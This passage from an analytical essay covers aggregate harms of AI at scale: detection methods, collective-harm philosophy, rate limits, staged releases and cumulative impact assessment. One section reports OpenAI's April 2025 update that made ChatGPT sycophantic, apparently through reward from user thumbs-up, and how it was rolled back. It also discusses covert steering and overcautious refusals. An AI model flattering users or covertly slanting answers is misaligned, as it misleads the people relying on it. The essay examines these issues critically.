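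In a related paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) present a statistical method that compares each group's share of reports with its share of users. If teenagers make up 10% of a chatbot's users but file 25% of the reports that it gave bad advice, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. They might just be more likely to report bad advice. But if they file at most 1.5 times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, their risk of harm is at least 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.7, times the average.

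The administrator will want to check after every report, and repeated checking normally produces false alarms. One version of the test avoids this by using an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 for each group and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to profit unless the group's share of reports exceeds a chosen limit. The test raises an alarm if the $1 bet on any group grows to $290. For a group that stays within the limit, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however often the administrator looks.

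The researchers tried this on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the limit set at twice a group's share of vaccinated people, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Across all the versions and limits they tried, it took between 34 and 111 reports to flag that group. The researchers already knew which side effect to look for, so an administrator without that knowledge might have been slower.

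Aggregate harm is harder to find this way. People who get an accurate answer that slightly favours rent control have nothing to report. If the lean affects all users equally, each group's share of reports also stays the same, so the test would not flag any group. An administrator could compare the total number of reports with the number for an earlier model, but this only helps if people notice the problem. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to rule-breaking content.

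Reports are more likely to be useful when they come from people who see many cases at once. For example, a teacher with thirty similar essays can notice a resemblance that a student who sees only their own essay would miss.

### Searching public posts for new harms

People also describe problems in public without filing a report. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for such descriptions on Reddit. The researchers collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 communities. A language model picked out about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or worry about AI. It labelled each one by features such as who was affected and how serious the writer considered the problem, and wrote a short summary. It then drew topics from the summaries and repeatedly merged similar ones, which produced 12 categories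 with 47 subcategories.

The researchers did not give the model a list of known harms, so the method can find harms that experts have overlooked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Other growing concerns included employers who adopt AI before it is ready, and agents that expose private data. Posts can also come from people who have never used the product and so don't appear in the provider's logs.

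The counts are much less reliable than the list of topics. To test the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 70% were about AI harm, which suggests that some 170,000 of the 575,000 were not. The researchers report that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure applies to a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. One of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If the same share (2%) of the roughly 5.1 million posts rejected overall were relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 and found only about 80% of all relevant posts. That estimate is rough because it rests on a single missed post.

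Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general population. The study counts fears as well as experienced harm, and some posts may be AI-generated. A rise in posts may reflect a news story or a growing community. Rowe and colleagues present the method as an early warning and do not claim it measures how common a harm is. If a new topic appears, a provider can search its own logs for it or test it in an experiment.

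Like user reports, public posts are limited to what people notice. They are a good way to hear about a discontinued AI companion, but not about a small shift in opinion.

### Records kept by affected third parties

The organisations that are harmed often keep the most direct evidence of it. Websites log their load, courts record how many claims they receive, and volunteer projects record how long contributions wait for review. These records cover every company's AI at once, and they exist whether or not anyone complains.

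But they seldom identify the cause. A court can see that its caseload has risen, but not how much of the rise is due to AI. A provider could help by publishing how many requests its agents sent to a site each hour, so the site could compare those counts with its slowest periods. Estimating the effect would still require one of the causal designs described earlier, such as a staggered release.

Third-party records are most useful when they began before the AI's release. Biologists, for example, report their methods in published papers, so anyone could count how often they choose each of two sound methods each year and see whether one is displacing the other. This requires no access to private conversations and no cooperation from a provider. A faster change in groups that use AI heavily would be a reason to investigate further, although those groups may differ in other ways.

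### What monitoring still misses

Many outcomes occur outside the product, so its logs don't record them. If a chatbot discusses rent control with a million people, the logs won't show how they voted. If someone asks it for a message to a relative, the logs won't show whether the two stopped talking. Tamkin and colleagues write that better models would not remove this limit, and suggest combining logs with surveys and studies of real-world effects.

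A provider's logs don't include people who never use AI, even when AI traffic makes a web page load more slowly for them or a writing tool has altered the posts they read. Many of these people can't report the cause because they don't know it. For example, someone who finds a museum's site slow will probably blame the museum.

When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer receives no logs and may not know how many copies exist. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. If the model has a bias, only public posts, surveys and third-party records can reveal its effects, and they rarely show which model someone used.

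No company's logs show the total across companies. If ten providers each send a website 9 requests a second, each provider sees only a modest number, but the site receives 90, which is close to the limit for a server that can handle 100. The same problem affects estimates of harm to users. Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so a growing share of their total depended on this assumption.

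## When a total effect counts as a harm

Suppose experiments and usage logs both show that a chatbot changed a million people's views on rent control. That effect could be a harm, a benefit or neither. To decide which, an evaluator has to ask what would have happened without the chatbot, whether the losses outweigh the benefits, who bears the losses, and whether those people agreed to the risk.

### Baselines, benefits, burdens and consent

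*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes a factory owner whose waste poisons a girl downstream. The act was wrong because the results would have been better if the owner had acted differently, which assumes there was a safer way to get rid of the waste. Any claim of harm depends on such an alternative.

The rent-control answer can be compared with at least two baselines. Compared with having no chatbot, readers may be better informed, even with the slant. Compared with a neutral version of the same answer, which the provider could have released just as easily, they are worse off. Norcross argues in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that the right comparison depends on context. For AI, the context is usually a decision. The no-chatbot baseline suits a decision about whether to offer the product. The neutral-answer baseline suits a decision about how the product should behave,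 so a provider can't defend a bad default by saying that people are better off with the product than without it.

The comparison has to include benefits as well as losses and measure what the action changes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) warns against giving each action an equal share of the total. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person can join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people. Joining saves no one, because the four are enough, but equal shares would credit the fifth person with 20 lives and so favor joining, leaving the ten to die. Equal shares can also make an action look too harmless. One more request to the museum's busy server delays other visitors far more than you would expect from the average wait.

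Benefits can outweigh harms and still be unfairly distributed. If agents save their users thousands of hours and the museum pays an extra $300 a month, the total effect is positive, but the museum gets none of the benefit. Consent also matters, because it affects whether the person who bears a loss has a complaint, though it is a loss either way. Someone who asks for advice accepts some influence, but the museum's other visitors never agreed to wait.

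### The no-difference argument

Even if the total is clearly bad, someone might argue that nobody did anything wrong:

1. Each action in the set changes nothing that anyone could notice.
2. An action that changes nothing noticeable is not wrong.
3. So no action in the set is wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Parfit's best-known example challenges the second premise. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

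One of Parfit's two explanations of why these "Harmless Torturers" still act wrongly is that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice. If no single turn made the pain any worse, a thousand turns could not do so either. Each torturer therefore adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to as much as he used to inflict on one.

The other explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. Parfit preferred this at first because it doesn't require unnoticeable pain to exist. But Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the harmful group. Parfit also changed his mind, writing in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, that we never need to appeal to what a group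 does together.

### Kagan's thresholds and Nefsky's objection

Kagan attacks the first premise instead. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing. But if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, any one customer who had stayed away would have prevented an order for 25 birds. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. In general, if n similar acts do a total harm of B and a total good of G, then

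expected net effect of one act = (G − B) / n

which is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total good.

Kagan argues that the torture case works in the same way. The victim, when asked about pain, answers "no" if no switches have been turned and "yes" if all thousand have. The answer has to change at some point, so at least one turn makes a difference to how the victim feels, and each torturer risks being responsible for that difference.

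Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that no single turn need cause the answer to change. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes her example of a meter that shows only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Near one kilovolt, a fluctuation in the machine or the room could switch the display at any moment, so it would be a mistake to attribute the switch to the latest increase. Similarly, there may be no exact number of fish whose removal leaves a lake's population unable to recover.

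The blog post answers that the fluctuations don't remove the threshold. Whatever fluctuation occurred, the display would have switched at some voltage but not at a slightly lower one. Similarly, a fish population has an exact number of young fish, even if the word "healthy" is vague when applied to it. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) partly agrees. He argues that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, but that crossing it may be imperceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, Kagan has not shown that crossing the threshold does any harm.

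Kagan's reply is therefore strongest where the outcome changes at a definite threshold, as with an election result or a page that fails to load. It is weaker for a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement, where it depends on Parfit's claim that unnoticeable changes can matter.

It also assumes that nobody knows how close the threshold is. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew that 66 other chickens would sell that day could buy the 67th without affecting any order. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports a related objection by Mark Budolfson, that spare stock in a supply chain can make us confident that we are far from any threshold. We can be similarly confident about a website with plenty of spare capacity. But it would be a mistake to infer from one harmless request at a quiet hour that requests are always harmless. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021)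 calls this the first-increment fallacy, which is generalising from the first step in a series to later steps that behave differently.

### One provider and many providers

A provider that sets the behaviour of every copy is in the position of a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who chose to make all thousand turns of the switch, though no single turn made a noticeable difference. Users choose whether to ask about rent control, but the provider decides how its model describes it, and in the earlier example that one decision changes 2,000 votes. The first premise of the no-difference argument is therefore false of the provider's decision, even if it is true of each reply.

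A provider's defence that others sent most of the traffic may fail even when it is true. Suppose eleven providers each send nine requests a second to a server that can handle 100. The load is 99 requests a second and the mean delay is one second. If any one provider stopped, the mean delay would fall to a tenth of a second, so each provider's requests make nearly all the difference to the delay.

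The defence applies again when each contribution is small. If 990 providers each send one request every ten seconds, the load is again 99 requests per second, but if one provider withdrew, the mean delay would fall by only about 0.09 seconds, which hardly any visitor would notice. But in an hour that provider adds about nine hours to everyone else's combined wait. Whether those nine hours matter depends on Parfit's claim about unnoticeable losses, or on Kagan's point that a slightly longer delay will occasionally make someone give up.

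### Rose's prevention paradox

Sometimes the total effect is serious harm to a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose studied this problem in medicine. Suppose a chatbot makes some users seriously dependent on it, and a safeguard would halve everyone's risk.

| | High-risk users | Low-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100,000 | 50 million |
| Risk per person per year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
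| Cases per year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cases the safeguard prevents | 500 | 2,500 |
| Users who need the safeguard to prevent one case | 200 | 20,000 |

Most cases occur among low-risk people because that group is so large. A provider that protected only the high-risk group would miss five-sixths of the cases. But the safeguard helps each low-risk user very little, lowering their risk from 0.01% to 0.005%. This is the prevention paradox. *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, from the University of Cambridge, describes such a policy as "brilliant for the population" but of marginal use to any individual.

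The paradox does not show that the safeguard is worthwhile. If it takes each user ten minutes a year, preventing one case among low-risk users takes about 3,300 hours of other people's time, compared with 33 hours among high-risk users. Spending 3,300 hours might be justified to prevent a serious breakdown, but not to prevent a few bad evenings. *Sick individuals and sick populations* says that protecting susceptible people and reducing everyone's exposure do not usually compete, but that finding and controlling the causes of the overall rate should come first.

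A cause of harm is also hard to find when everyone is exposed to it equally. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, describes a possible health risk from soft drinking water. Because all of Scotland's water is soft, comparing sick and healthy Scots could not have revealed the risk. The pattern appeared only when researchers included other parts of the United Kingdom. Similarly, if every copy of a model gives the same answer, comparing its users will show who is most susceptible to the answer, but not its overall effect on them.

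### Four hard cases

An effect can be beneficial overall and still give people grounds for complaint. For example, an assistant might recommend a flu vaccine whenever someone asks about winter illness. Suppose this leads to a million extra vaccinations, prevents 2,000 hospital stays and causes one serious reaction. The total is clearly a benefit, although 998 in every 1,000 of the newly vaccinated people would have stayed out of hospital anyway. People who never used the assistant also benefit, because they are less likely to catch flu from those who did. The person who had the reaction has suffered a loss, which is easier to justify if the recommendation was open and mentioned the risk. A hidden instruction to steer people towards vaccination could produce the same total, but it would wrong users by deceiving them.

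Convergence on a true belief is harmless in itself, but a provider cannot be sure in advance which of a model's answers are true. Suppose 70% of people would answer each of 100 factual questions correctly without AI. With AI, everyone gives the model's answer, which is correct on 95 questions. Average accuracy rises by 25 percentage points, a large net benefit. But on the other five questions, accuracy falls from 70% to zero, and nobody is left to point out the mistake. The sensible response is to keep the benefit while preserving some independent checking, especially on questions where a shared mistake would do serious damage.

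Net benefit is a poor guide to a one-point shift in a close vote, because people who disagree about the candidates also disagree about whether the shift is good. If one voter in a hundred switches sides, the margin changes by two points. A provider that considers every margin from ten points one way to ten points the other equally likely should estimate a 10% chance that this changes the winner. Parfit cites an estimate of about one in 100 million for a single vote in a large, closely contested American state. Voters have accepted that other citizens' votes decide the outcome, but not that a company's wording may decide it. Accurate information may also move votes, and that doesn't harm the election. But if reversing the model's lean would reverse the result, the lean has decided the election, and the losing side has a fair complaint whichever candidate was better.

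The last case is an agent that saves its user five minutes by fetching a page from a small archive. If the server has plenty of spare capacity, the delay to other readers is trivial. If it can handle 100 requests a second and already gets 99, the fetch adds 100 seconds to the combined delay, which is still less than the user gains. Six requests for the same page would add about ten minutes, twice the benefit, though one would have served the user almost as well. If the server is already at its limit, the fetch may help to shut out other readers. The archive put its pages online for people to read, so it has arguably consented to ordinary requests, but not to bursts that stop people from reading them. Even when the total effect is positive, the user gets the benefit while other readers wait and the archive pays to serve the requests.

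### Do limits wrong individual users?

A person whose own request is harmless can reasonably object if a provider refuses it because of what millions of strangers do. The refusal may burden that person considerably and prevent no noticeable harm. In the safeguard example, 19,999 of every 20,000 low-risk users lose ten minutes a year without avoiding any harm.

Nefsky shows in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* why calculating the expected harm of each act does not answer this objection. Ms. Lavish drives her large car for fun most Sundays, flies often and heats an indoor pool. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips can produce the same emissions, and so the same expected harm, as one of Lavish's. If that harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure of a drive, everything Lavish does is permissible by this calculation. If it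 is large enough, Green's rare outing is wrong too. Similarly, a provider that judged each request by its expected harm would treat someone who checks a museum's opening hours once a year like someone whose agent checks them every minute.

One reply is that a provider can often reduce the total without refusing anyone. A user who asks about rent control is entitled to an accurate and useful answer, but not to a slightly slanted one, and a user who wants the opening hours isn't entitled to six requests when one would do. The provider can change these defaults without taking away anything the users asked for, so the objection hardly applies.

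A provider needs a stronger justification when a limit takes something away, such as a fetch that the user needs today. The provider then has to show that the total effect is serious, that a milder change would not be enough, and that the burden falls mainly on those who contribute most. A daily allowance would meet the last condition better than a ban on single requests, because it would stop an agent that checks every minute but not one that visits once a year. The allowance could still be unfair to someone with an unusual need, such as a researcher who has to read a whole archive before a deadline, so the provider should also offer a way to ask for more.

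## What a provider can change

A provider can reduce an aggregate harm by changing how its model replies, how much the replies vary, how many requests and messages its copies send, or how fast a new version reaches everyone. Experiments or everyday use support some of the measures below, while others are only proposals.

### Behaviour: treating a reply as a policy

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants them to behave. The document points out that many people with different aims send Claude the same message, so Claude's decisions about how to reply are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining 1,000 people who send that message and choosing the reply that would be best across the whole group.

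Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Nearly all of them want to avoid an accident, and the few who don't could get the same information from warning labels, so a plain answer is best. If they ask how to make a virus more contagious, one malicious person in the thousand could be reason enough to refuse.

This exercise mainly deals with differences in what people intend. In the rent-control example nobody means any harm, and the problem is that all 1,000 people get the same slightly favourable reply. Another passage in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and colleagues, January 2026) is closer to that problem. It warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude may still give an opinion or call a claim false, but it should prefer replies that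 help people weigh the evidence for themselves, and it should avoid making everyone's views more alike. The document's web page had a nearly identical preface in late November, so the January text is probably still current.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

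*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives two examples of defaults a provider can set. If a user wants to learn a skill but asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. The model should also encourage contact with other people where that fits the user's goals. These defaults could help with gradual harms such as lost skills and loneliness, but they deal with one user at a time.

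OpenAI also refers to scale in its *Model Spec* (2025), where it pledged not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that this part has not changed. But a slight, unintended lean is hardly manipulation, so the default that the model should approach questions objectively covers the rent-control answer better.

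The revised Spec also requires explicit permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what is socially acceptable. One page request is acceptable, so a million copies that followed this rule would still each send one. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override, although the change may make little practical difference.

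### What one copy cannot see

A single copy of a model has no information about how many other people are asking about rent control this week, or whether the museum's server is handling 50 requests a second or 99. OpenAI's 2025 Spec says that changing a model's behaviour cannot address every risk.

Thinking in terms of policies answers part of this objection. A copy can consider what would happen if everyone got the same reply without counting the other conversations. But it has to notice the slant first, and a model may miss a slant in its own reply that an editor would accept. The best policy for page requests depends on the load, which the copy can't see.

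A copy that tried to correct the total by itself could also do harm. If it slanted its reply against rent control to offset what it assumed other copies were doing, every other copy might do the same, and the total would lean the other way. The user would also get a worse answer. According to the new Spec text that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what society should choose undermines human agency.

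Caution about sharing views can also do harm, because a reply that gives a weak argument as much space as a strong one misinforms the reader. Askell and colleagues stress that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe.

Providers can change a model's lean by changing its instructions, as the test of Grok's post explanations showed. But the line researchers removed had a specific effect on one product, so the result doesn't show that a general warning about nudging would work as well. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

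### Variety: several options or a coin flip

A provider can build in variety by having each reply present several defensible options, or by letting chance decide which option a copy of the model favours. Telling every copy to avoid uniformity won't create variety if they all reason alike. If one copy decided to recommend the less common of two statistical methods, the others would probably do the same, and the whole field would switch to that method.

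In the earlier example, if all 1,000 research teams use a model that always favours method A, 860 of them choose method A. If a coin flip decides which method the model favours for each team, about 500 teams choose each method.

Suppose one of the two methods has a hidden flaw, and nobody knows which. If the model always favours A, either 860 or 140 studies will be flawed, with equal probability. With the coin flips, about 500 will be flawed whichever method has the flaw. The expected number is 500 with or without the coin flips, so variety doesn't make the average study any better. But it avoids the worst outcome and leaves plenty of studies using each method, which makes the flaw easier to discover.

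Variety does harm when one option is known to be better. If A gives the right answer in 90% of studies and B in 80%, the coin flips move 360 teams from A to B and cause 36 more wrong answers. People would not want a chatbot to choose a medicine dose by coin flip. When the evidence slightly favours A, the model can recommend it, explain how strong the evidence is and mention B.

Listing the options leaves the decision with the user, but it makes replies longer, and many people will take the first one. But the order may matter less than the wording. In the e-book experiment, far fewer people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first than when it promoted them.

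Both companies already ask their models to offer several options in some situations. Askell and colleagues note that someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want more than one. According to 日本時事新聞, the new Model Spec calls for a brief account of the main trade-offs when several approaches are reasonable and the user probably wants to compare them. A biologist who seems happy with one method might therefore hear about only that one, even though the field would benefit if biologists heard about both.

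Even when users each want a single answer, a provider could spread them across several methods by having the model pick one at random. The trial with the farming cooperative shows that this is possible, but also why the provider should do it openly, since the participants didn't know that a coin had picked the agent's side. It would be more honest to tell the user that the methods are all sound and that the model is suggesting one at random. The provider should also make the random choice only once per project, so that the model doesn't contradict itself the next day.

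Randomising which way an AI's answers lean is a poor remedy for slanted opinions. Suppose half the million people who ask about rent control got a slightly favourable answer and the other half a slightly unfavourable one. By the earlier calculation, about 1,000 votes would move in each direction and cancel out, but every reader would still get a slanted answer when the provider could have given them all a neutral one.

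Turning up a model's randomness setting is easier than designing coin flips, but less effective. Even after Begin and colleagues turned it up, no number of copies of one model was worth as much as two independent advisers.

### Volume: fewer requests and better timing

A single copy of a model can't measure the total load its provider puts on a website, but the provider's fetcher can count the requests that pass through it. The provider should therefore set volume limits in the fetcher rather than rely on the model's judgement.

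The simplest limit is a cap on requests per site. Suppose the museum's server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 60 from other visitors and 39 from one provider. The mean delay is one second. If the provider caps its requests at 20 a second, the load falls to 80 and the mean delay to 0.05 seconds. About half of the provider's requests then have to wait or do without a fresh page.

The same cap wouldn't suit every site, because twenty requests a second would overwhelm an archive that can handle five but barely affect a large news site. A fetcher could instead slow down whenever a site takes longer than usual to reply. This would also account for other companies' traffic, which adds to the delay. Computers have used a similar method to control congestion on the internet since the late 1980s.

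Some overloaded sites specify how long a fetcher should wait before trying again. Waiting helps, but fetchers can overload the site again if they all return at once. For example, if the museum's server turns away 300 requests and they all come back exactly ten seconds later, it receives three times as many as it can handle in a second. If each request waits a further random time of up to 30 seconds, the server gets about ten a second. The user has to wait longer for an answer, or accept one without that page.

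Stored copies can reduce the load much further when many people want the same page, but some users then get older information. To limit this, the provider could use a stored copy only when a site reaches its cap. It could also keep copies of rarely changing pages longer than copies of a live counter.

Stored copies are the best established of these measures, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already use them. In tests, none of the three companies' services waited as instructed and then tried again. The tests did not include a cap.

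A provider can also limit how often an agent contacts people without being asked. In the basic-income experiment, exposure rose sharply once a daily digest and suggested topics included the economy, so leaving out such prompts should keep exposure lower.

Limiting how often an agent contacts each person may not help much. In that experiment, additional persuasive conversations did not change people's views any further, so an agent that raised a policy with everyone once a month might have nearly the same effect as one that raised it every week. Limiting which subjects an agent can raise looks more promising. For example, it could remind people of a registration deadline but discuss the candidates only if asked. Some people would then miss an explanation they would have welcomed.

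### How OpenAI withdrew its sycophancy update

The faster a provider releases an update, the more people a problem reaches before anyone notices it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too agreeable.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

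Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the update gave good results. The company also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed these doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. It had not asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch tests measured it. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on AI, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

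The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. According to a post by chief executive Sam Altman, quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, free users got the old version back first.

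Rollback is an effective way to stop a bad update. OpenAI could do it quickly here because it ran every copy itself and still had the old version. But the rollback couldn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

A slower release would have limited the damage. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If the company had held the update at 10% of users over the weekend, it would have reached at most about 50 million people. That would probably still have been enough to expose the problem, because it was so striking. A slight lean in answers about rent control, however, would not have drawn complaints at any stage of the release.

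OpenAI needed to test for the harm directly, for example by measuring how often the model endorsed a plan it should have questioned, and to decide in advance what result would stop the launch. More user ratings would not have helped, because people liked the agreeable replies. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over such problems even when user ratings are good.

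### A release with triggers fixed in advance

In a staged release, a growing share of users gets the new version while a hold-out group keeps the old one for comparison. Companies commonly release software this way to catch technical faults. Catching an aggregate harm this way requires different measurements.

Suppose a provider with 50 million monthly users has a new version that can visit websites, which the old one could not. It keeps 10% of users on the old version until the final stage, and spends at least a month on each stage. Its plan might look like this:

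| Share of users | Measurement | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Average stance of replies about rent control, on a five-point scale | 0.1 points away from the old version | Restore the old version and correct the lean |
| 10% | Support for rent control among people who asked about it, on a hundred-point scale | 0.65 points away from the hold-out group | Stay at 10% and use the old version for this subject |
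| 50% | Mean delay at small websites that agree to share their figures | 50% longer than before the release | Return to 10% and cap requests per site |

At 1%, about 10,000 people ask about rent control in a month. That is enough to measure the lean accurately but too few to measure its effect on opinion. If 15% of them answer a survey, the provider gets 1,500 answers, but it needs about 13,000 per group to detect a shift of one point. At 10%, the same response rate gives 15,000 answers. The second trigger would then go off about 85% of the time if the true shift were one point, and 5% of the time if there were no shift.

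The first two measurements detect only differences between the versions, so neither trigger would go off if the old version leaned just as far. To find a lean that both versions share, the provider would have to compare them with a deliberately neutral reply.

### Harms that a small release does not reveal

Congestion may not appear in a small release. Suppose the museum's server can handle 100 requests a second and already receives 70. The new version would add another 29 once everyone had it.

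| Share of users with the new version | Load (requests per second) | Spare capacity | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0.033 seconds |
| 1% | 70.3 | 29.7 | 0.034 seconds |
| 10% | 72.9 | 27.1 | 0.037 seconds |
| 50% | 84.5 | 15.5 | 0.065 seconds |
| Everyone | 99 | 1 | 1 second |

No visitor would notice the difference at 10%. Even at 50%, a straight-line projection from the delay gives about 0.1 seconds for the full release, a tenth of the true figure. The third trigger would go off at 50% because the delay has nearly doubled, although it is still too short to bother anyone.

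The provider can do better by projecting spare capacity, which falls in a straight line as more users get the new version. In the basic queue, spare capacity is one divided by the mean delay. It falls by 2.9 when 10% of users have the new version, so it should fall by 29 when everyone does, leaving only 1. Real measurements are noisier, and a difference of four thousandths of a second in the mean delay is easy to get wrong.

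Social effects are harder to detect in a small release. The writing tool moved average opinion by 0.057, on a scale from 0 to 1, when everyone used it. In the same model, the shift is about 0.0007 if a random 1% of people use it. Comparing users with non-users would not reveal this shift, because both groups read the edited posts.

A provider can avoid this by first releasing the new version to everyone in one region and nobody elsewhere, instead of to a random 1% of all users. If people there mostly read posts by others in the region, the shift among them should be close to 0.057, about 80 times as large as with the random 1%. The museum's server would also receive nearly its full future load if most people who ask about the museum live in the region. Wikipedia would learn much less about its future load, because a region with 1% of the users would add only about 1% of the future requests.

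With a single region, the provider can detect a large effect but not a small one, because a local news story could easily move opinion as much as a small effect would. Detecting an effect as small as the covert chatbot's would take well over a hundred regions on each side of the comparison. People in the first region also face the risk before anyone knows how large it is, so the provider should at least avoid a place that is about to vote on rent control.

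## Harm to which many providers contribute

Suppose a museum's server can handle 100 requests a second and receives 40 from human visitors. Ten AI companies each send it seven more a second. One company alone would raise the load to 47 and lengthen the mean delay by about two thousandths of a second, so each company would find nothing wrong when it tested its own traffic. Together they raise the load to 110, which overloads the server.

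A legal claim against one of the companies would probably fail, because courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If one company stopped, the load would fall to 103, which is still more than the server can handle. The site would recover only if two companies stopped, so each company could truthfully say that the damage would have happened without it. The no-difference argument has the same form.

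It would help if fetchers sent requests more slowly when a site slows down. But a company that limits its requests leaves more of the site's capacity to competitors that don't, so voluntary restraint may not last.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes harms by whose interests they damage. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as someone who suffers discrimination from a biased facial recognition system. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a country that treats its citizens equally, and also affects people the system never scanned.

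By this division, the slow museum site is a collective harm, because the loss is the sum of many visitors' waits. If a political lean shared by several chatbots decides an election, the harm is societal, because even people who never used a chatbot have an interest in a fair vote.

Smuha argues that European law relies too much on individuals to challenge harmful practices. People may not know about the harm or may be unable to prove its cause, and their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. They may also have agreed to the practice in return for something they wanted, although their consent doesn't protect anyone else. All of this applies to a reader of the rent-control answer.

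Environmental law has long dealt with similar problems, since a little pollution from each of many factories can ruin a river. Smuha suggests borrowing three of its tools:

- public impact assessments, on which anyone can comment;
- an independent body that gathers information, like the European Environment Agency;
- rights to obtain information, take part in public decisions and go to court without proving a personal injury.

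The independent body looks most useful when many providers contribute, because somebody has to add up their effects. But Smuha concedes that damage to democracy is much harder to measure than an oil spill, and her paper does not examine how well the environmental tools have worked.

### Cumulative impact assessment

An ordinary environmental impact assessment covers one project, such as a quarry. A cumulative assessment starts from the river or forest the project would affect. The assessor lists everything else that affects that river or forest, estimates the combined effect, and compares it with what the river or forest can tolerate.

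The best-known legal definition of a cumulative impact, from American rules of 1978, is the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. Under those rules, such impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The White House withdrew the rules in 2025. The European Union's directive on environmental assessment similarly requires developers to consider how a project's effects combine with those of other existing or approved projects.

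Size thresholds can exempt projects whose combined harm is significant. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting projects below a certain size without considering their combined effect. Small peat-cutting projects had escaped assessment while the country kept losing bogs.

The museum example shows other weaknesses. Suppose the ten companies arrive one after another, and each has to assess the total load before it starts. The first eight pass, because they bring the load only to 96. The ninth would bring it to 103 and fails, even though it would send no more requests than the others. Each newcomer also treats the existing load as normal, so nobody asks the earlier companies to cut back. And if the ninth company doesn't know how much traffic the others send, it may wrongly conclude that there is room.

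An assessment usually happens once, before approval, but use of a chatbot can double in a year without any new decision. The assessment may also require a company only to describe the combined effect, not to reduce it. For AI, regulators would therefore have to repeat the assessment and have the power to divide a limit on that effect among all companies, including those already operating.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

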